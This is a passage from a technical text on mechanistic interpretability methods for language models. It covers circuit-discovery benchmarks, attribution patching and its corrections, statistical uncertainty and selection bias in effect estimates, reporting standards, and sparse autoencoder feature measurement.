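EAP-IG performed best on average in the original benchmark. It extends edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, by averaging the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Exact patching, which patches each connection and measures its effect, did not reliably do better. On the indirect object task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures connections one at a time, so it misses interactions between them.

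The benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, so its true connections are known. For this model, each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. The leading version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, while another version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and plain EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random ranking. These results come from only one artificial model, but they suggest that the method with the most faithful circuits is not always the best at finding the true connections.

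BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, single out Nikankin and colleagues' entry for its CMD scores and one by Mondorf and colleagues for its CPR scores. The first drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between resamples of the data, then controls the mix of helpful and harmful ones. The second averages the scores from four methods. On the indirect object task, the main results were:

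| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

The two winners' leads in CMD are tiny, and neither winner led on every combination of model and task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, Nikankin and colleagues' entry did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. Mondorf and colleagues' method has scores for only three combinations.

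EAP-IG's two scores on GPT-2 small, an area under the curve of 1.85 and a distance from 1 of 0.03, cannot come from the same curve. A curve with an area of 1.85 has a distance from 1 of at least 0.85. The benchmark must therefore score a different circuit for each measure, presumably one chosen for connections that help and the other for connections with strong effects, whether helpful or harmful. The same method can find one circuit that matches the model and another that far outperforms it on the same task, so each score applies only to the circuit it was computed on.

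EAP-IG's advantage at large circuit sizes may not carry over to small ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in three Pythia models on a copying task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, which tests connections by actually replacing them, recovered 79 to 99 per cent. These circuits had roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the models' connections, and results in that size range have little influence on CPR and CMD.

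### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would have scored. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, first against three strict standards:

- The circuit should outscore the model on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
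- After a researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score.
- Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two of the circuits came from models compiled from known programs, and both behaved as expected. The other four came from trained transformers. An induction circuit met the second and third standards, and a circuit for completing Python documentation met the third. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year met none. A pass is limited evidence, because it means only that the data did not reveal a failure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a failure.

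They then compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between the model's input and output. A published circuit passed if it was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of the random ones. The indirect object and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the model's connections. The other two passed when the random circuits had 30 per cent. This is strong evidence that the published circuits contain connections that matter. But if a behaviour needs every connection in a circuit, a random circuit that lacks any one of them will fail, so even very large random circuits can be easy to beat.

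Removing circuits gave less clear results. Removing a published circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model, but not always more than removing a random circuit drawn from the whole model. For the indirect object and later-year circuits, replacing the entire model's activations with values from matched prompts did less damage than replacing the circuit's activations alone. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, without making either circuit noticeably less faithful.

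*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran the comparison on a larger scale, with 75 circuits from five Pythia models, five kinds of input and three samples of each. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random competitors. A circuit no better than its competitors would have a 1 in 101 chance of coming first, so each result is significant at about the 1 per cent level. Even a weak circuit can pass this test, so passing does not show how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

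The same study shows how a reported score can come from testing a larger circuit than the one reported. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher who reports a small set of connections therefore has to test exactly that set, and test the random sets the same way.

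### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit beats random circuits, a different circuit may do equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such circuits by searching once, then searching again with a penalty for reusing connections. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the right name higher on every prompt. The two shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections that appear in at least one of them. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, with accuracies between 91 and 100 per cent.

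If two nearly separate circuits each recover 100 per cent of the model's accuracy, those percentages cannot be shares of one total. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms, and that researchers should not expect a search to find a unique one.

Their results support the first part of this claim better than the second, that the circuits work independently. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent, around chance. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the other connections left in the model interfere. The shared ones seem important, since Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and found that 11 common connections were enough for over 90 per cent accuracy. Three of those gave 86.7 per cent on their own.

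These three connections form a path from the input through the first MLP and one head in layer 10 to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. Each connection therefore has almost no effect when measured alone, much like a component in an OR arrangement. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task.

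They found good circuits without the three connections when they split the task by the order of the names, and take this as evidence that no core is indispensable. But splitting the task may make it easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without working out which name occurs twice.

The output measure also matters, because accuracy does not measure how much the model favours the right name. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6 to 34 per cent. This suggests that fewer circuits can reproduce a behaviour when it is defined more strictly.

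### Circuits that work on other tasks

A circuit may also recover behaviours other than the one it was meant to explain. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) searched two language models for circuits that predict gender from different cues. For each cue they chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for stereotypes, found on prompts such as "The nurse identifies as", recovered 100 per cent of the performance on prompts such as "She identifies as", which state the gender and so require no stereotype.

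A circuit found on one variant of a task can even score higher on a second variant than the circuit found on that second variant. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits for variants of the indirect object task in GPT-2, keeping 5 per cent of the connections. The circuit found on the standard two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, while circuits found on the "filler" and "letter" variants scored 0.33 and 0.42 on them. All three scores are low, so the result may reflect a poor search more than a shared mechanism.

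The result for Llama is harder to dismiss. Its stereotype circuit may recover all of the performance on a task, but to show that the circuit is specific to stereotypes, a researcher would also have to show that it recovers much less of the performance on related tasks. The overlap also has practical consequences. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 neurons chosen for their role in stereotyped predictions, the probability of the expected answer fell by 20.6 percentage points on stereotyped prompts and by 11.6 points on factual ones.

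### Reproducing the model's mistakes

When a model usually gets a task right, a circuit's average score depends almost entirely on the prompts the model answers correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore scores circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 95.6 per cent of the normalised logit difference. It agreed with the model on about 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong, and it answered the rest of those correctly.

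Weighting these figures by how often the model errs gives an overall agreement of about 98.8 per cent. A rule that always picked the right name would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time without explaining how the model works. A high score on this task therefore supports a claim about how the model succeeds, but not about how it fails.

Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the model's errors under mean ablation, although all three methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution. On the Python documentation task, however, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors about as well as correct answers (69.4 and 65.6 per cent respectively).

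To find out what the indirect object circuit was missing, the study used 63 rules to choose heads to add at particular positions. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random extensions with a matched structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors, and shifting the output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4 per cent.

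Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. For the 137 additional errors that the extended circuit reproduced, the study replaced this information with its value for the word "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of them. The model's choice of recipient therefore depended partly on the object being given. The original circuit had left out this influence, which lowered its average score only slightly.

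A simpler explanation for part of the gap on other tasks is that models often make mistakes when two answers have similar logits, and even a slightly inaccurate circuit can reverse such a close choice. On one set of science questions, a Llama circuit agreed with 80.0 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. Among correct answers whose logits were as close as those of the errors, agreement was only 46.7 per cent, so close choices could account for the whole gap on these questions. On the indirect object task, every circuit tested still reproduced correct answers better than errors when the logits were similarly close.

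## Estimating effects from approximations and limited data

Measuring every effect exactly takes a separate run for each component on each input. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, reads one 1,024-token prompt. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024), so patching each one on 1,000 prompts would take about 32 million runs.

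Researchers avoid most of this computation by estimating effects from gradients and by testing a limited set of prompts. But a gradient estimate can be wrong even for a single prompt, and the average effect over a few prompts can differ from the average over all similar prompts, even if each effect is measured exactly.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from three passes through the model. It assumes that the output measure changes in a straight line as a component's activation changes. Let $a$ be the component's activation on the clean prompt, $r$ its reference value and $m(a)$ the output measure. The gradient $\nabla m(a)$ lists how fast the output measure changes with each number in the activation. For a small change,

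$$m(r) \approx m(a) + (r - a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the removal effect:

$$m(a) - m(r) \approx (a - r)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose a component's activation is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The clean activation minus the corrupted one is (2, −2), so the attribution score is 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.25) = 1.5.

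Running the model once on each prompt in a pair gives the activations. One backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, then gives the gradients for all components at once. A thousand pairs therefore take 3,000 passes, however many components the model has. EAP does the same for connections between components, using the gradient at the input of the receiving component.

Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging, so a search is less likely to miss a component whose positive and negative effects cancel across prompts. This average estimates the component's mean absolute effect rather than its mean effect.

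### When the gradient is flat

The straight-line assumption fails when the output measure levels off. Suppose $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, so the output measure rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the output measure from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution score is 3 × 0 = 0.

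Using the gradient from the corrupted run gives the opposite error. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3.

Integrated gradients, an older method for measuring the influence of a network's inputs, averages the gradient along the whole path between the two values:

$$m(a) - m(r) = (a - r)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(r + t(a - r)\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average slope is 1/3, so the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exact. In practice, researchers calculate the slope at only a few points, which reintroduces some error.

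| Where the gradient comes from | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 1 | 3 |
| Both runs, averaged | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Five evenly spaced points, ending at the clean run | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The whole path | 1/3 | 1 |

### Corrections for attention and cancellation

Attention weights often level off like this. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's on the clean prompt. Replacing the first token's key, the vector that attracts attention to it, with the key from the corrupted prompt makes its score 2 lower than the second's. The first token's share of the attention then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient on the clean run is so small that attribution patching would predict a fall of only 0.02.

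Kramár and colleagues correct this with a method called AtP\*. They recalculate the attention weights exactly after each change and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every head and position takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

AtP\* also corrects for errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly adds 1.00 to the output measure and later layers respond by subtracting 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of that response is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, so a 10 per cent error in one part makes the total ten times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. This stops such errors from hiding an important component, but it can also overstate an effect that really does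 cancel.

Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B whose scores this correction greatly improved. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its low score, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting how many runs it took to find the components with the largest measured effects. Attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer important components. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of the cancellation correction, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. These results concern the ranking of components, and they state that they have no evidence on how closely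 the estimated magnitudes match the measured ones.

### Other replacements for the gradient

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which approximates integrated gradients with five mixtures of the clean and corrupted prompts' input embeddings. This takes much less compute than following a separate path for each component, but all the components' activations change together along the path, so the estimate is not exact even with many mixtures.

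For example, suppose the output is the product of two activations, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Removing either has an effect of 1, and the ordinary gradient on the clean run gives exactly this effect. If both activations rise steadily as the input changes from corrupted to clean, the average gradient is only 0.5, halfway between the removal effect of 1 and the restoration effect of 0 in this AND arrangement. EAP-IG can therefore underestimate a removal effect, although it can correct for a flat gradient in other cases.

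*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides a network's output among its parts by working backwards through the layers and treating the nonlinear part of each step as a constant. It holds the attention weights fixed in an attention head and the divisor fixed in a normalisation step. For the nonlinear function in an MLP, it uses the ratio of output to input on the clean run.

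For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 3$, that ratio is 1/3, so the estimated effect of replacing 3 with 0 is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Replacing 3 with 1 has a true effect of 0, but the estimate is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. They measured agreement with exact patching using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers fall on a rising straight line. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. This gap is extreme, but RelP also did better across the other models, especially on MLP outputs and the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues had expected gradients to work better for small components than for whole layers, because replacing a layer makes a bigger change. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

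*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which targets a kind of self-repair inside attention. If a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information, lowering one token's score shifts attention to the other and barely changes the output. Both scores have gradients near zero, even though the two tokens together matter. GIM adjusts the gradient of the step that turns scores into attention weights, holds the normalisation divisor fixed and rescales the gradients.

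The paper reports state-of-the-art results on finding circuits, and each of the three changes contributed, but it doesn't explain theoretically why they help. GIM's success at finding circuits also doesn't make its scores accurate estimates of individual effects. In the example with two tokens, changing one score has an effect close to zero, so a method that rates that score highly is measuring something other than its individual effect.

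### Checking scores against measured effects

Barez and colleagues argue for standard ways to evaluate interpretability results. For attribution scores, researchers need to check both whether the scores rise with the measured effects and how much they differ from them in size. Correlation measures only the first. Suppose three components have measured effects of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3 and attribution scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, although every score is twice the measured effect.

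Effect-size error is the average distance between the scores and the measured effects. With $e_i$ for the measured effect of component $i$ and $\hat{e}_i$ for its score,

$$\text{Effect-size error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{e}_i - e_i|$$

In the example, this is (1.5 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.8, as large as the average effect itself.

EAP-IG shows how much the two checks can differ. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that its scores always had a correlation above 0.8 with measured effects, and that this correlation was higher than EAP's. But its effect-size error was smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction. EAP-IG also ranked the full set of connections less accurately than EAP, although it was generally better at identifying the top 50 or so.

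Those top connections can determine whether a circuit works. On subject–verb agreement, EAP underestimated the effect of the connection from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections. EAP-IG found that connection much earlier. On the indirect object task, however, circuits based on measured effects soon recovered over 80 per cent of the logit difference, but those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60 per cent.

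The safest use of attribution scores is to choose which components to measure. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-scoring components one at a time, which exposes any with falsely high scores. Falsely low scores are harder to find, so a check should also include a random sample of low-scoring components.

Kramár and colleagues also propose a way to bound the size of any missed effect. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then finds the smallest effect that the data can rule out for every remaining component. This requires the effects within a subset to be approximately additive, so strong interactions between components can make the bound unreliable.

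### An interval for five prompts

Even with exact patching, the estimated mean effect has some uncertainty because it depends on which prompts were chosen. Head A's effects on its five prompts were 2.5, 0.5, 3.0, 0.0 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.27. If the five prompts are a random sample from a larger set of prompts of the same type, the standard error of the mean is 1.27/√5 = 0.57. This is roughly how much the mean would vary between samples of five prompts.

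A 95 per cent *t* interval multiplies the standard error by 2.776, the value for a sample of five:

$$1.5 \pm 2.776 \times 0.57 = -0.08 \text{ to } 3.08$$

If effects are roughly normally distributed, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way contain the true average. Five prompts are therefore not quite enough to rule out an average effect of zero.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data:

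1. Draw five prompts at random from the original five, allowing repeats. One draw might give effects of 2.5, 2.5, 0.0, 1.5 and 3.0.
2. Calculate their mean, here 1.9.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means.

Five prompts give only 3,125 possible ordered draws, so we can calculate the bootstrap interval exactly. It runs from 0.5 to 2.5, which excludes zero, but bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for such small samples, so the *t* interval is more trustworthy here. With 100 prompts and the same standard deviation, the *t* interval would shrink to 1.25–1.75.

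The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as an effect share. The researcher recalculates both the effect and the gap on each resample. The same approach works for a whole circuit if the researcher repeats the search on each resample.

### How stable effects and circuits are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much effects vary across prompts by patching every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on the indirect object task and on Greater-Than, the task of choosing a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

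The average can still be measured despite this variation. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10 per cent. But the variation makes the average a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt, and makes connections with similar averages hard to rank. EAP's averages were also generally lower than the exact ones, and testing more prompts won't correct a consistent underestimate.

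Small changes in the ranking can change which connections enter a circuit. To measure this, the study resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the circuit search with EAP-IG. It compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index was 0.561 across models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

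The study also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts:

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
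| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The study interprets the higher overlap for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, but this is uncertain. New datasets should vary by chance at least as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, so other differences between the datasets may explain the gap. The circuits also differed greatly in quality. On the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new datasets.

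The choice of settings also affects which circuit a method finds. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs. The versions combined scores differently and used different reference values, so they were partly estimating different quantities.

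The amplitude of the noise used to corrupt prompts also changed which connections were in the circuit. Across amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. But across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared, and seven appeared in over 80 per cent of the circuits.

The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets this threshold. The threshold is stricter for small circuits. Two seven-connection circuits that differ by one connection have an index of 0.75, while two 100-connection circuits can differ by 11 and still have an index of about 0.8. Researchers should therefore report circuit size with the index.

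The study reports several limits. Its circuit searches used only EAP and its variants, and its exact measurements covered only GPT-2 small on two tasks. All three tasks were simple, so results could differ for reasoning or open-ended writing. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, which could hide a stable core of important connections. Limited data and approximation errors can also make circuits unstable, so instability does not prove that a behaviour has no unique circuit.

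### What an average can hide

A precise average can still describe few of the prompts. If a component has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the others, its average effect is 1, but its effect isn't 1 on any prompt. The LessWrong post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two projects in which averages misled the author. In one, an SAE feature seemed important for the indirect object task, but its activations showed that it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name came first.

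The other project steered a model on a set of questions about gun rights. As the steering got stronger, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly, but the probability fell on a significant fraction of the questions. The post recommends reporting the variance with the average. Coverage, the fraction of prompts on which the effect exceeds a threshold, makes such patterns easier to see, especially if researchers report positive and negative effects separately. But coverage is uncertain in small samples too. Head A's coverage of 80 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 logits has a 95 per cent interval from 28 to over 99 per cent.

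If researchers suspect a reason for the variation, they can estimate the effect separately in each subgroup. Let $W(x)$ be some property of the prompt, such as the order of the names. The average effect among prompts with value $w$ is

$$\tau(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x) - m(x; S \leftarrow r) \mid W(x) = w\big]$$

*A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a guide to a set of interpretability tests, illustrates this with a hypothetical attention head whose average effect is 0.3. Its effect is 0.9 on sentences with complex syntax and 0.0 on simple ones. These average to 0.3 if a third of the sentences are complex.

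Researchers should choose the subgroups before they see the effects. Head A averaged 2.33 on three prompts with one name order and 0.25 on the other two. If name order made no difference, the three largest effects would still all fall in the group of three by chance one time in ten. Trying several ways to divide the prompts would make a difference like this even more likely to appear by chance. For the same reason, the LessWrong post warns against testing many possible explanations.

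Researchers can also check whether the effect stays the same when they reword the prompt. If three paraphrases gave effects of 2.4, 2.6 and 0.2, the third would suggest that the component's effect depends on the wording as well as the task. Researchers should report how much effects vary both between paraphrases of the same prompt and between different prompts.

Paraphrases do not count as independent prompts. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of each of head A's five prompts, and the head has the same effect on every version as on the original. Treating all 50 results as independent would reduce the standard error from 0.57 to 0.16, although the researcher has learned nothing about other prompts. A bootstrap should therefore resample the five original prompts and keep each one's paraphrases together.

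### Why the largest scores are too high

Researchers who select the highest scores tend to select positive errors too, and the resulting overestimate can be large.

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect on a task, and a researcher estimates each head's effect from a few prompts with a standard error of 0.57, the same as for head A. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 144 estimates will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or about 1.5, which is the same as head A's measured effect. An estimate of 1.5 is therefore much weaker evidence of a real effect when the head was picked for having the highest estimate than when it was chosen in advance.

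In a more realistic model, some heads do have effects. Suppose the true effects vary around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimates have standard error $s$, and both distributions are normal. For a head with estimate $\hat{e}$, the expected true effect is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\,\hat{e}$$

If $\sigma$ and $s$ are both 0.57, the expected true effect is half the estimate, or 0.75 for an estimate of 1.5. With 100 prompts and the same spread of effects across prompts, $s$ would be about 0.13, and the expected true effect would be about 1.43.

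The simplest remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did. Errors on the new prompts didn't affect which components were chosen, so they don't bias the new estimates upwards. Exact patching on the original prompts removes the approximation error but keeps any overestimate that comes from the choice of prompts.

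Researchers should also report the new result for every component they selected. If they chose ten heads and published only the five that did best on the new prompts, they would reintroduce the same bias. Paraphrases of the original prompts are a weak substitute for new ones, because they may share whatever made the first estimates too high. Similarly, researchers should search for a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another, where they should also test random circuits.

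### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the measurement and to judge how far it might be off. For head A, a report could contain the following:

| What to state | Example for head A |
|---|---|
| Component | Output of head A at every token position |
| Intervention | Removal from clean runs |
| Reference value | Head A's activation on each prompt's corrupted partner |
| Output measure | Right name's logit minus the other name's |
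| Inputs | Five prompts: three with one name order, two with the other |
| Effect and baselines | 1.5 logits; clean average 4.0, corrupted average −2.0 |
| Variation between inputs | Standard deviation 1.27, range 0.0 to 3.0; averages of 2.33 and 0.25 for the two name orders |
| Uncertainty | 95% *t* interval from −0.08 to 3.08, treating the prompts as a random sample |
| Selection | Whether the researcher chose head A in advance or from a search, how many components the search covered, and whether these prompts were new |
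| Estimator | Exact patching |

If the effect was estimated with an approximation, the report should name the method and its settings. It should also state how well the estimates correlate with measured effects on a sample of components, and how far they differ in size. For a circuit, it should also give the number of connections, the average Jaccard index across bootstrap samples and the results under other reasonable settings. Publishing the effect on each prompt lets readers calculate their own intervals and check subgroups that the researcher did not consider.

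## Measuring features by removing them and by steering

Two researchers who measure the same attention head are studying the same object, because the head is part of the model's architecture. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) exists only relative to the dictionary that defines it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

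Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its coefficient and $b$ is a constant. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the activation.

Removing a feature subtracts an amount that depends on the other features in the dictionary. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the output equals its first coordinate. In a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficient of (1, 0) is 3, so removing it lowers the output by 3. In a dictionary with (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so removing (1, 0) lowers the output by 2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. A report of a feature's effect therefore has to name the SAE as well as the feature.

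The error term can also distort the measurement. Some experiments remove the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and run the model on the result, which drops the error term as well. Suppose the loss is 3.00 for the intact model, 3.12 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 3.15 when the feature is also removed. Comparing 3.15 with 3.00 gives the feature an effect of 0.15, but 0.12 of that comes from losing the error term. Subtracting the feature from the original activation avoids this problem because it keeps the error term.

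### The error term as a component

Marks and colleagues kept the error terms and measured their effects alongside those of the features. They studied subject–verb agreement in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They measured the indirect effect of each component, meaning either one feature's coefficient or one whole error term at a single token position.

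To remove a component, they gave it its value from the other prompt, or set it to zero if the input had no paired prompt. They measured the output as the log probability of the verb form that suits the other prompt minus that of the form that suits the clean one. With this sign, a positive effect means that the component was supporting the right verb, so the indirect effect equals the removal effect.

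They estimated these effects with integrated gradients at ten points, because plain attribution patching underestimated them in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They averaged the estimates over prompts and kept every feature and error term above a threshold.

About 100 of these components were enough to recover most of Pythia's performance on the task, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half. The comparison is uneven, however, because an error term is an entire vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues left out the residual stream's error terms, the best performance any circuit reached fell severely. Leaving out only the error terms of the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. They also scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because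 early features respond to particular words that the test prompts did not contain.

Removing a few features destroyed performance on the task, even with every error term intact. Since the circuits also needed the error terms, the features and the unexplained part seem to work partly as an AND, and neither has a fixed share of the behaviour. The circuits that Marks and colleagues explained feature by feature had 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21 and was much smaller than the circuits that recovered most of the performance.

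### Variance explained and loss recovered

Researchers commonly use two figures to describe how much an SAE misses. Variance explained compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the activation itself:

$$\text{Variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

Loss recovered compares the model's predictions. It needs the model's loss when intact, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero:

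$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

With losses of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0 for zero, SAE and intact, the SAE recovers 1.9 of 2.0, or 95 per cent.

The two figures can disagree because later layers may depend heavily on directions that vary little. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second affects the output. An SAE that reproduces just the first explains 99 per cent of the variance and preserves nothing that matters. Marks and colleagues report both figures for their Pythia SAEs, including these four:

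| Activation | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Rise in loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
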